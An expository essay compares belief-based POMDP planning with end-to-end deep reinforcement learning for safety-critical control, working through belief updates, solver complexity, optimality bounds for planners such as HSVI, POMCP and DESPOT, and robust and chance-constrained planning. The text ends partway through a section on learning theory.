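# Belief-Based Planning and End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Control: Interpretability, Guarantees and Predictability

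## Two ways to control a system that cannot see its full state

Aircraft, cars and robots depend on controllers, programs that choose the next action from sensor data, which rarely includes everything that matters. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car at an intersection. The car should cross only if the traffic light is green and no ambulance is coming. A camera monitors the light, and an audio sensor may pick up a siren. Bad weather can obscure the light and background noise can drown out the siren, so the car has to act without knowing for certain whether it should cross.

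Engineers have two main ways to build a controller that cannot observe the full state. A belief-based planner keeps an explicit probability for each possible situation, updates those probabilities as readings arrive, and computes which action has the best expected outcome. End-to-end deep reinforcement learning trains one neural network, by trial and error, to turn raw sensor readings into actions without keeping those explicit probabilities. Researchers who favour planners often say that planners are easier to interpret and to back with guarantees, and that trained networks are opaque and unpredictable. Whether they are right matters most in safety-critical control, where a wrong action can kill people.

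### The model behind a planner

Planners of this kind work on a mathematical model called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and operations researchers developed it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it to a wide readership in artificial intelligence. In the notation of Schäfers and colleagues, a POMDP is a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma, b_0, Z, O \rangle$:

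- $S$ is the set of states. A state describes everything relevant to the task, which here means the car's position, the colour of the light and whether an ambulance is coming.
- $A$ is the set of actions, such as crossing and waiting.
- $T$ gives the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R$ gives the reward $R(s, a)$, a number that scores taking action $a$ in state $s$.
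- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its face value.
- $b_0$ is the probability of each state at the start.
- $Z$ is the observation space, the set of all observations the sensors could deliver.
- $O$ is the observation model. It gives the probability $O(z \mid s)$ of observation $z$ in state $s$.

"Markov" refers to the assumption, built into $T$, that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

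The controller never receives the state itself. It has a history of past actions and observations, and it can compress that history into a belief, a probability distribution $b$ over the possible current states. Kaelbling and colleagues explain why the compression loses nothing useful. Given a correctly computed belief, no further detail about the past would improve the estimate of the current state or raise the expected reward. They accordingly divide the controller into a state estimator, which maintains the belief, and a policy $\pi$, which selects an action from it. (More loosely, any rule that selects actions from a belief, a history or a single observation is a policy.) The value of a policy is the discounted reward it can expect to collect:

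$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

This sum runs on forever. A planner may instead look only a fixed number of steps ahead, and that number is its horizon.

After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $z$, the state estimator replaces the old belief $b$ with a new one, $b'$, by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(z \mid s'') \sum_{s} T(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}$$

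The sum over $s$ in the numerator is the predicted probability of each new state $s'$, calculated from the old probabilities and the effects of the action. Multiplying by $O(z \mid s')$ then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator rescales the results to add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this prediction with a robot in a corridor of four cells, where the third cell is the goal. The robot can tell only whether it is at the goal, and each move has a one in ten chance of going the wrong way. It starts with probability one third in each of the other cells. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for the four cells are 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot is probably at the eastern end, but the probabilities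 for the first two cells never drop to zero because any move can fail.

### One alarm at the intersection

Some invented numbers show what the update does for the car. Suppose the light is plainly green, so that only the ambulance is in doubt, and suppose its presence or absence does not change during the few moments in question. The prior chance of an ambulance is 0.05. The siren detector fires with probability 0.9 if there is an ambulance and 0.2 if there is none. It fires, and the belief that an ambulance is coming becomes

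$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.045}{0.235} \approx 0.19$$

The alarm has nearly quadrupled the belief, but the road is still much more likely to be clear, because ambulances are so rare that false alarms outnumber true ones by about four to one. If the alarm had not sounded, the belief would have fallen to about 0.007.

Suppose crossing is worth +10 if the road is clear and −100 if it is not, and waiting is worth −1. At belief $b$, crossing has an expected reward of $10(1-b) - 100b$, or $10 - 110b$, which beats waiting whenever $b$ is below 0.1. If the car has only one decision to make, the best policy in this model is to wait after an alarm, when crossing would be worth about −11, and to cross at the starting belief of 0.05, when crossing is worth 4.5. The car then crosses despite a known one-in-twenty risk that an ambulance is there. The computation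 is correct, and whoever chose the rewards set the acceptable risk, perhaps without noticing. A penalty of 10,000 instead of 100 would lower the threshold to about 0.001, but no finite penalty would lower it to zero.

The same numbers show why the planner needs the whole distribution. After the alarm, the most probable state is still a clear road, with a probability of 0.81. A controller that assumed this state was the true one would cross, for an expected reward of −11. Kaelbling and colleagues write that acting on the most probable state can be plausible in some cases, but that a controller has to take its degree of uncertainty into account.

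The answer changes if the car has two decisions, with no discounting and a new, independent detector reading between them. If it waits at belief 0.05, the detector will stay silent with probability 0.765, and the car can then cross at a belief of 0.007 for an expected 9.3. If the detector fires, the car waits again. This plan is worth about 5.9, against 4.5 for crossing at once, because waiting now provides information the car can use. The belief below which the car crosses immediately drops from 0.1 to about 0.035. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that POMDPs have no separate category for information-gathering actions, because in general every action both changes the world and yields information about it. They call such a plan a policy tree. It specifies a first action, then a next action for each possible observation, and so on down to the horizon. Some planners work out the whole policy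 before the controller goes into service, while others search forward from the current belief at every step.

Schäfers and colleagues built a benchmark from the intersection with different figures. Its detector never misses an active siren, but when no siren is active it gives a false alarm half the time, so a silent detector means no ambulance is coming at that moment. The siren switches on or off with probability 0.2 at each step. The penalty is 100 for arriving at the far side on a red light and 200 for arriving while a siren is active.

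### Learning the same task from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, collects rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more. The method is "deep" when the policy is a neural network with many layers, and "end-to-end" when a single network maps raw observations to actions. For the intersection, engineers would build a simulator, put an untrained network in control, and feed it camera frames and sound.

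Q-learning is a common way of doing the adjustment. For each available action the network outputs a number $Q$, an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow. After every step the training algorithm shifts the network's weights so that the estimate for the action just taken moves towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(z', a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action. In use, the controller takes the action with the highest estimate.

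Suppose ambulances appeared at 5 per cent of the simulated junctions, the detector behaved as above, and each run ended after one decision. The estimate for crossing after an alarm would settle near −11, the average reward for those crossings. A perfectly trained network and an exact planner would then make the same choices. The planner would compute them from a prior, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate that somebody had written down, but the network's designers would not need to specify any of these.

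That difference matters when the designers make a mistake. Suppose they put an ambulance at half of the simulated junctions to give the network enough practice. Silence still leaves an 11 per cent chance of an ambulance in that simulator, so the network learns to wait even then, and the car never crosses on real roads. A planner with a prior of 0.5 would behave just as badly, but an engineer could find that number in the planner's model and change it, whereas the corresponding fault in the network is spread over its weights.

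Like a planner, the network needs to use the past, since one camera frame does not show what happened a moment ago. Designers can stack the last few frames into a single input, as Schäfers and colleagues did for the end-to-end network in their comparison, or they can use a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes an early recurrent network for Atari video games. An image of 84 by 84 pixels passed through three layers that detect visual patterns, a recurrent layer, and an output layer with one $Q$ for each action. Hausknecht and Stone trained the pattern-detecting and recurrent layers together from scratch. In one test, they blanked the screen in the game of Pong with probability one half at every step. The network received one frame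 at a time and still played well, so it must have combined information across frames to track the ball. On nine ordinary games, it did about as well as a network with stacked frames. Later, *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) reported that a carefully tuned recurrent network outperformed more specialised learning methods in 18 of 21 environments.

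A network trained this way has no explicit belief, but it may carry much of the same information. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks on small tasks whose POMDP they knew, so they could compute the correct belief (or approximate it with samples) and compare it with the hidden state. In one task, a cue at the start of a 50-cell corridor tells the agent which way to turn at the end. The belief in this task contains at most 6.67 bits of information. The hidden states of the best networks shared about 6.5 of those bits, and no network that shared fewer than 5 reached the maximum reward. When the researchers added irrelevant variables, the hidden states carried less information about them as training went on. These results are good evidence that training on reward alone can produce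 something close to a belief, but weaker evidence that anyone could read that belief off the network, because mutual information measures only how much one quantity reveals about another in principle. Calculating it also required the true model, so an engineer who uses end-to-end learning because no model is available cannot repeat the check.

"End-to-end" and "reinforcement learning" are separate design choices, and road vehicles often use only one of them. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) defines end-to-end driving as treating the whole path from sensory input to driving command as one learning task, whether the network learns from reward or by imitating people. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that imitating human driving logs is still the dominant method. It found that reinforcement learning directly from pixels takes too much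 computation to be practical for networks of the size that driving systems use, because training can take billions of simulated steps and each step means running and adjusting the whole network. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a small "teacher" on a compact description of the scene, with positions and lanes in place of pixels, and then trained a camera-based "student" to copy it. Evidence about networks that learned from both reward and raw images therefore comes mostly from games, simulators and small robots, and it may not carry over to the systems on the road.

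### Designs in between

Many designs combine a learned part with a planning part, or put an explicit estimate of the state inside a learned controller. The planner's weakness is the observation model, since nobody can write down the probability of every possible photograph of a traffic light. Schäfers and colleagues instead use a perception model, a trained network that turns an image into probabilities over the colours of the light. The system uses those probabilities to update its belief, and an ordinary planner then chooses actions. *Compositional Learning-based Planning for Vision POMDPs* (Deglurkar, Lim and colleagues, 2021) approximates the belief with a set of particles, which are weighted sampled states. One trained network scores how well each particle fits the camera image, another generates images the robot might see next, and a planner searches through the possible futures.

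Lanier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, kept the learned policy and added an estimator that predicts meaningful features of the state from the image, alongside features that the network learns on its own. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the hidden state that the policy reads with an explicit estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. Nothing in the recurrence forces this pair to agree with Bayes' rule, so it may not be a true belief even though it has the format of one.

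Planning can also be added after training. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the car maker Xiaomi, describes a teacher that learns from penalties for serious safety events, a bonus for reaching the goal, and six scores for driving quality. When the teacher drives, a short search can sample alternatives to its preferred action, simulate each a few steps ahead, and replace the preferred action if an alternative scores better by a fixed margin. Because the teacher sees the true simulated scene, it plans without a belief. The student that drives from cameras runs without the teacher.

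Deployed systems also mix the two approaches, so a verdict on planners or networks alone would not settle much about them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model whose parts exchange learned numerical codes and can be trained together from end to end. The model also produces explicit representations of objects and road elements, and a separate layer on board the vehicle checks every trajectory the model generates. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, also trains its driving system with reinforcement learning in simulation.

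### The claim and its four parts

Schäfers and colleagues argue that end-to-end networks are unsuitable for safety-critical settings because they are often hard to explain, "do not exhibit any guarantees on their behavior", and perform unpredictably. They say planners often give results that are easier to interpret, come with guarantees on optimality, and find better policies. They offer these claims as motivation for their method, and their experiments test only some of them. Deglurkar and colleagues make part of the same case more cautiously, writing that end-to-end policies "may lack interpretability". Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that networks running from raw pixels to steering commands risk "black box failures". Waymo sells the alternative to such networks, and it says the layer that checks its vehicles' trajectories is itself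 AI-based.

Planners are credited with guarantees of optimality, while networks are criticised for lacking guarantees about their behaviour. An optimality guarantee is a theorem that a policy's value, computed in the model, is within a stated distance of the best possible. A safety guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, a specified bad event cannot happen or has at most a stated probability. The car at the intersection can have either without the other. Crossing at a belief of 0.05 is exactly optimal in the one-step problem but carries a one-in-twenty risk of disaster. A car that always waits provably never drives into an ambulance's path, but it receives −1 at every step. Theorems about planning algorithms bear on optimality. The relevant evidence for safety is proofs about particular controllers, which researchers can attempt for a trained network as well as for a planner.

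Both kinds of guarantee hold only if their assumptions do. Kaelbling and colleagues define planning as finding the best behaviour "given a complete and correct model", and the belief matches the true probabilities only if the model is right. Suppose the model assumes that the siren detector at the intersection detects nine in ten ambulances, when it actually detects half. If the detector is silent, the planner computes a risk of 0.007, but the true risk is about 0.03.

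Interpretability is how well a person can find out why a controller acted as it did. The planner has an evident advantage here because an investigator can look up the belief, the threshold and the rewards behind a decision. In the example of the faulty detector, the investigator would find a clear record of a wrong number, which they could at least check against the world. Studies that ask people to explain or anticipate a controller's choices can test whether people actually understand planners better once the belief covers thousands of states and the plan looks many steps ahead. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a review of self-driving technology, errors are easier to trace to their source in systems built from separate modules, but these systems need more computation and depend heavily on labelled training data. A modular system need not keep a belief,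 though. It can pass only its single best guess from one module to the next, which would send the car across after the alarm.

The fourth property, predictability, is how well people can foresee a controller's behaviour in new conditions before they deploy it. A controller can be predictable without being interpretable, and vice versa. Engineers might run an unreadable network through a million simulated junctions and know its failure rate there very precisely, while a planner whose every number they can inspect can still surprise them when a sensor fails in a way its model omits. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* describes modular systems as behaving predictably "within their established capabilities", which excludes the unfamiliar conditions in which prediction is hardest. Evidence about predictability can come from controlled experiments that run both kinds of controller on the same task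 and then degrade the sensors, from deliberate searches for situations in which a controller fails, and from the accident and incident records of aircraft and road vehicles in service.

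## What the optimality theorems promise

The guarantees that researchers credit to planners are theorems about the value of the policy an algorithm returns. According to complexity theory, almost certainly no algorithm can find the best policy for every POMDP in a reasonable time, so existing theorems either guarantee an approximately optimal policy or hold only under certain conditions.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

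If a controller sees the state, known algorithms can compute an optimal policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the controller receives only observations and plans over a finite horizon. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, and computer scientists expect them to take exponential time in the worst case. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that a controller with polynomial memory and polynomial time for its decisions most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy, even if its designers have unlimited time for computation beforehand.

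The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a POMDP. The formula has the form "there is an $x_1$ such that for every $x_2$ there is an $x_3$", and so on. Some policy in the POMDP has an expected payoff of at least 0 exactly when the formula is true. A fast planner could therefore decide such formulas quickly, and deciding them is the standard example of a PSPACE-complete problem. According to *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026), when the formula is false, every policy's expected payoff in this construction is at most $-(1/2)^{p/2}$, where $p$ is the number of variables. Approximating the value to within an error that small is therefore just as hard. With 40 variables, the error is about one millionth, which is more precision than most engineers need. For coarser approximation, *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*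 (2011) gives reasons to think that efficient algorithms cannot guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best one either.

With an infinite horizon, the exact problem is undecidable: no algorithm, however slow, answers it correctly in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, built on an older result about probabilistic automata, which are machines that change state at random as they read a string of letters. No algorithm can decide in general whether some string brings such a machine to an accepting state with more than a given probability. A POMDP whose observations carry no information is such a machine, with actions as its letters. Madani and colleagues found that without discounting, even approximating the best value is undecidable.

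Discounting makes approximation possible, because rewards far enough ahead hardly count. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and values lie between −100 and 100. Rewards after step 90 then change the total by less than 1, so an algorithm can ignore them and solve a finite problem. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that this kind of truncation yields the discounted value to any precision, even when the model is known only to lie within a set. The same paper shows that approximation may not settle whether the value exceeds a given threshold. A procedure that tries longer and longer horizons can stop once it has established that the value does, but may otherwise run forever. The computation can also be infeasible in practice, since three actions and two observations give about $10^{70}$ different 90-step futures.

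Researchers have looked for restricted classes of POMDP that are easier to solve. In one class, called "revealing" POMDPs, the observations disclose the true state from time to time. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) proves that approximating the long-run average reward in this class is EXPTIME-complete, so an algorithm exists, but any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

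### Closing the gap between two bounds

The oldest planners with guarantees work out a policy in advance, and they rely on a simple fact about plans. Take any fixed plan, such as a policy tree, and write down its expected reward from each possible state. This list of numbers is the plan's alpha-vector, $\alpha$. If the controller is unsure of the state, the plan's value is the average of those numbers weighted by the belief, $\sum_s \alpha(s)\,b(s)$. The best value available at belief $b$ is the largest such average over all plans:

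$$V(b) = \max_{\alpha} \sum_s \alpha(s)\,b(s)$$

Smith and Simmons (2012), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*, use a test problem that makes a convenient illustration. A rover earns 10 for sampling a good rock and loses 10 for sampling a bad one, and it has a noisy sensor that can check a rock first. Suppose the rover stands on the last rock, which is good with probability $p$, and suppose the sensor makes no mistakes at this range. Sampling at once has the alpha-vector (10, −10), for a good and a bad rock respectively, and is worth $20p - 10$. Checking first and sampling only a good rock has the vector (9.5, 0) if the discount factor is 0.95, so it is worth $9.5p$. Driving away has the vector (0, 0). A planner can discard this last vector, because checking does at least as well in both states. The other two lines cross at $p \approx 0.95$, and above that point the rover should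 sample without checking. (The belief at which the car should stop crossing the intersection is also a point where two such lines meet.)

Even a small problem has too many possible plans to list. With three actions, two observations and a horizon of five steps, a policy tree has 31 decision points, so there are $3^{31}$, or about $6 \times 10^{14}$, possible trees. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) avoids listing them by keeping a lower and an upper bound on the best value. The lower bound is represented by a modest set of alpha-vectors and starts with the worst-case reward of repeating one action forever. The upper bound starts with the value a controller could obtain if it saw the true state. The algorithm then searches forward from the initial belief. At every step it picks the action with the highest upper bound and the observation that contributes most to the remaining gap between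 the bounds. If the action is a bad one, further work on it will lower its upper bound until another action has a higher one. After the forward search, the algorithm goes back through the beliefs it visited and tightens both bounds at each.

HSVI stops when the gap at the initial belief is at most a chosen $\varepsilon$, which guarantees that the value of the policy it returns is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. If a user interrupts the algorithm earlier, the current gap still bounds how far the policy's value is from optimal. Smith and Simmons also bound the number of updates. For three actions, two observations, a discount factor of 0.95, an initial gap of 100 and a target of 1, their formula gives roughly $10^{72}$. They call the bound conservative, and they ran HSVI on a rover problem with 12,545 states. A later implementation, described in *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2012), kept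 the same guarantee and ran up to a thousand times faster.

A related algorithm, SARSOP, handles larger problems by concentrating on the beliefs that optimal policies can reach. Barenboim and Indelman (2025), in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, note that both algorithms become too slow when the number of states is very large, because they compute a complete belief, with a probability for every state, at each point they examine.

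### Searching forward from the current belief

Online planners avoid that limit by sampling. POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning) draws one particle from the current belief and simulates a possible future from it. At each step of the simulation, it favours actions that have done well so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. When the simulation leaves the part of the tree already explored, a simple default policy chooses the actions until the horizon. POMCP uses the total reward to update the running averages of the actions it used. It repeats this process many times, then takes the action with the best average.

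These averages converge to the optimal values in the limit, but no theorem gives their error after a given number of simulations. In *DESPOT*, Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) report a lower bound on POMCP's worst-case running time that is a tower of exponentials, $\exp(\exp(\ldots\exp(1)\ldots))$. If a branch with an excellent outcome looks poor at first, the bonus for trying it again grows so slowly that POMCP may not return to it in any practical amount of time.

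The limit result also fails when sensor readings are continuous. As Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022) explain in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, the simulator then never produces the same observation twice, so each observation starts its own branch with a single particle. Within that branch, the planner treats the state as known and assigns no value to gathering information.

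The DESPOT algorithm of Ye and colleagues has a finite-time guarantee. It fixes $K$ scenarios in advance, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of random numbers that determines the outcome of every later chance event. A scenario and a series of actions therefore produce exactly one future. DESPOT compares all policies on the same scenarios, and its search tree includes only the observations that occur in them. With three actions, 100 observations and a horizon of ten, the full tree has on the order of $6 \times 10^{24}$ nodes, while the tree for 500 scenarios has about $3 \times 10^{7}$.

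A large policy can fit the quirks of 500 sampled scenarios and do badly in others. DESPOT therefore subtracts a penalty for the policy's size, which is the number of decision points in its tree. Ye and colleagues prove that the search is near-optimal if the number of scenarios, $K$, is of the order of $|\pi| \ln(|\pi||A||Z|)$, where $|\pi|$ is the size of some near-optimal policy. They found that 500 scenarios can work well on some large problems, solved problems with up to $10^{56}$ states, and used the algorithm to drive a golf cart among pedestrians. But the guarantee is useful only if a small near-optimal policy exists, and a designer usually cannot know this without first solving the problem. In the worst case, the necessary number of scenarios is exponential. The bound also depends on $|Z|$, the number of possible observations, so it does not apply to continuous sensors.

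### A particle theorem, worked through

Lim and colleagues proved a theorem that does cover continuous observations. They replace the belief with $C$ weighted particles and treat the set as the state of a new, fully observed problem. To simulate one step, a planner picks a particle with probability proportional to its weight and generates an observation from it. The planner then moves every particle forward and multiplies each weight by the likelihood of that observation given the particle's new state. Planners made for fully observed problems can work directly on these particle sets.

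For this to be useful, the optimal values of the new problem must be close to those of the original. The proof introduces a third party, an algorithm that tries every action and $C$ random outcomes at every node of the tree. It is far too slow for anything but toy problems. Its estimates are provably close to the optimal values of the original problem, because weighted averages over many particles approach the true expectations, and they are provably close to the optimal values of the particle problem too. The two problems must then be close to each other. The number of particles that the proof requires is

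$$C = \max\Big\{\big(4\rho\, d_{\infty}^{\max}\big)^2,\ \ 64\rho^2\Big[\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta} + D\,\ln\big(24\,D\,\rho^2\,|A|^{1+1/D}\big)\Big]\Big\}, \qquad \rho = V_{\max}/\lambda$$

Here $V_{\max}$, the largest one-step reward divided by $1-\gamma$, bounds the size of any value. $D$ is the horizon, $|A|$ the number of actions, $\lambda$ the error allowed at each step and $\delta$ the probability that the guarantee fails. The divergence constant $d_{\infty}^{\max}$ is the largest factor by which a series of observations can raise the probability of a sequence of states, and it can be very large when the observations are images. With $C$ particles, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that the optimal action values of the two problems differ by at most $2\lambda/(1-\gamma)$.

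For a small problem with $V_{\max} = 100$, three actions, a horizon of ten, $\lambda = 1$, a divergence constant of 10, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the first term is $4000^2$, or 16 million. The second term contains the logarithm of about 8 million, which is 15.9. Multiplying this by ten and adding the logarithm of 20 gives 162, and multiplying that by 640,000 gives 104 million. The theorem therefore requires about $10^8$ particles per belief to guarantee an error of at most 40.

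An error of 40 is large for this problem. A $V_{\max}$ of 100 means that the reward at each step is between −5 and 5, so the total discounted reward over ten steps is between about −40 and 40. The guaranteed error is half the width of that range. It is this large partly because the formula sums errors over an infinite future. Counting only the ten steps reduces the requirement to about 15 million particles and the error to about 15.

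Both figures concern the values a planner calculates. A controller that acts on slightly wrong values loses a little at every decision, and another theorem by Lim and colleagues bounds the total loss. If the values are off by as much as 40, the bound is 1,600, even though the best and worst policies in the problem differ by at most 80. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 with the proof's settings requires about $2 \times 10^{13}$ particles, even if the planner solves the particle problem perfectly.

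Lim and colleagues used between 23 and 444 particles in their experiments. They tested each planner on five simulated tasks and gave it one second per decision. Their own planner, Sparse-PFT, searches over particle sets. The scores below are average rewards.

| Task | Particles per belief in Sparse-PFT | Sparse-PFT | POMCP | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag: catch a robot using range sensors | 96 | −9.0 | −16.0 | −51.0 |
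| Light Dark: find the origin, with good sensing only near a light | 134 | 58.9 | −14.9 | −85.0 |
| Sub Hunt: find and attack a submarine | 23 | 86.0 | 30.0 | 4.2 |
| VDP Tag: catch a moving target | 385 | 15.2 | not run | −66.8 |
| VDP Tag with 20 directions of movement | 444 | 19.3 | not run | −66.6 |

Sparse-PFT evidently works with a tiny fraction of the particles in the theorem. More particles generally helped, but on Light Dark and Sub Hunt performance stopped improving before the count reached ten. The theorem explains why the method improves as $C$ grows, but the evidence that a few hundred particles are enough comes from testing, which is also how engineers judge whether a neural network is good enough.

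More planning time can also make results worse. In the Light Dark experiments, a planner called POMCPOW did worse as its time per decision rose from 0.03 to 0.1 seconds, apparently because it grew more confident in a poor plan. A hand-written rule (go to the light, then to the goal) scored 62.0 on the same task, matching or beating every planner.

Long horizons also cause difficulty, because the theorem's failure probability contains the factor $C^D$. Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Think Fast and Far* that existing online planners tend to perform poorly beyond 15 steps. Their planner looks up to 3,000 steps ahead by sampling whole sequences of movements, and its convergence rate depends on how many actions it samples rather than how many exist. However, it converges to the solution of a modified problem that penalizes the controller for departing from a reference policy, and that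 solution may not be optimal for the original POMDP.

### Bounds that planners compute as they go

A guarantee is more useful if the planner can calculate it from the tree it has just built, as HSVI does. Barenboim and Indelman derived such bounds for online planners. Their method keeps only some of the possible observations at each node and does not rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. The missing probability then measures how much of the future the tree leaves out. Since no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, the part left out can change a policy's value by at most $R_{\max}$ times the missing probability, summed over the remaining steps.

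Suppose rewards lie between −5 and 5, ten steps remain, and at each step the tree keeps observations that account for 90 per cent of the probability. After $k$ steps the tree covers futures with a total probability of $0.9^k$, and the bound without discounting is about 21. If the tree keeps 99 per cent at each step, the bound is about 2.7. These bounds hold with certainty, whereas those of DESPOT and the particle theorem have some chance of failing. A second version of the method also omits some states, for problems where a complete belief would take too long to compute.

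*Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) bounds the value of each action by changing what information the controller has. Ignoring some future observations gives a lower bound, and replacing them with the true state gives an upper bound, because an optimal controller never does worse with more information. If one action's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others, that action is optimal and the search can stop. Similar reasoning shows when a controller can carry out several actions in a row without replanning.

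Such results are close to what engineers would want from a guarantee because they certify the decision at hand, but their conditions are demanding. Barenboim and Indelman assume discrete states, actions and observations, and a model that gives the actual probability of each transition and observation, whereas POMCP needs only a simulator. When Kong and Indelman estimate their bounds from particles, the guarantee becomes probabilistic again. In their title, "safe" means that skipping the planning step does not change the chosen action, not that the system avoids accidents.

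### Value in the model and safety in the world

All of these theorems compare a policy with the best policy in the model, so they don't guarantee good performance if the model is wrong, for example if it overrates the siren detector. The belief can also be wrong even when the model is right. Lim and colleagues' theorem about the loss from acting assumes an exact Bayesian update of the belief after each real observation. Their experiments used a particle filter instead, so the theorem does not strictly cover the controllers they tested. If a filter loses all the particles near the true state, the planner will optimise its actions for situations that the system is not in.

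Robust planning is the standard response to model error. The designer specifies a set of models, for instance every model in which the detector's hit rate is between 0.5 and 0.9, and the planner maximises the value under the worst of them. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* treats this as a game against an opponent who picks the model, and its approximation theorem shows that the problem is solvable in principle. Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, extended the missing-probability method to worst-case planning. Their bounds hold for any model in the set and at every point during the search, but only for controllers that observe the full state.

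The form of the set matters too. To calculate the best worst-case value step by step, Massas and Indelman let the opponent choose a different model from the set at every point in the tree. This is too pessimistic because a real detector has one hit rate, and a robust policy may give up a lot of reward to guard against combinations of errors that cannot occur. The guarantee also does not hold if the true model is outside the set, and the designer has no mathematical rule for how large to make it.

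Even with a perfect model, near-optimal expected reward does not guarantee safety. If the penalty for a crash is 1,000 and a policy's expected reward is provably within 10 of the optimum, its probability of crashing on each journey may still be one percentage point higher than the optimal policy's. That would be disastrous for a vehicle that makes thousands of journeys.

One response is to take crashes out of the reward and limit them directly. A constrained POMDP has a separate cost function, and the planner maximises expected reward among the policies whose expected cost stays within a budget. The usual method subtracts $\mu$ times the cost from the reward and adjusts $\mu$ until the policy just meets the budget. The best policy may have to choose randomly between actions. Suppose a fast route has a 3 per cent risk of a crash, a slow route has none, and the budget is 1 per cent. The controller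 should take the fast route one time in three, which meets the budget on average, but passengers on the fast route still face a 3 per cent risk.

Chance-constrained POMDPs limit the probability that a failure happens at any time before the horizon. If $r(b)$ is the probability, at belief $b$, that the system has just failed, the risk of continuing with a policy is

$$\text{risk}(b) = r(b) + (1 - r(b)) \sum_z P(z \mid \tilde b, a)\ \text{risk}(b_z)$$

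Here $\tilde b$ is the belief given that no failure has occurred, $a$ is the policy's action, and $b_z$ is the next belief if the observation is $z$. Limiting the total risk matters because small risks accumulate. A one-in-a-thousand chance of failure at each step becomes a 63 per cent chance over a thousand steps.

A limit on this risk constrains the optimisation, and if the planner calculates the risk exactly, the limit is also a safety guarantee. That guarantee depends on the model, as the optimality theorems do, and it is weaker if the planner estimates the risk by sampling. If a failure has a probability of one in a thousand, 500 random scenarios will contain no example of it about 61 per cent of the time. If the probability is one in a million, that rises to 99.95 per cent. A planner can then estimate the risk as zero because it has never simulated an accident. Designers can sample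 dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and correct for this with weights, but someone has to know in advance which scenarios are dangerous. Lim and colleagues mention an extension of the DESPOT analysis to this kind of sampling.

Safety over an unlimited time is harder still, because it is undecidable in general whether some policy avoids a set of bad states with more than a given probability. Discounting, which made approximation possible earlier, does not fit here, since a crash next year is no better than a crash today. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) adapts HSVI to the probability of eventually reaching a target state and shows where the standard method fails. Discounting shrinks the gap passed back from later beliefs at each update, but without it an action that leads into a loop can keep its upper bound at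 1 indefinitely, because each belief in the loop takes its bound from the next. The adapted algorithm periodically recalculates the upper bound over the whole explored graph to remove such loops.

### What theory offers to learned policies

Reinforcement learning under partial observability has its own theory, and the best-known results are negative. A learner starts without a model of its environment, so it has to find out how the environment behaves as well as compute a good policy. For example, a lock might offer three choices at each step and open only after the right sequence of ten actions, with no sign of progress until the end. There are 59,049 possible sequences. Any learning method needs about 30,000 attempts on average, or about $10^{14}$ if the sequence has 30 actions. A planner with a model of the lock can calculate the sequence almost at once.

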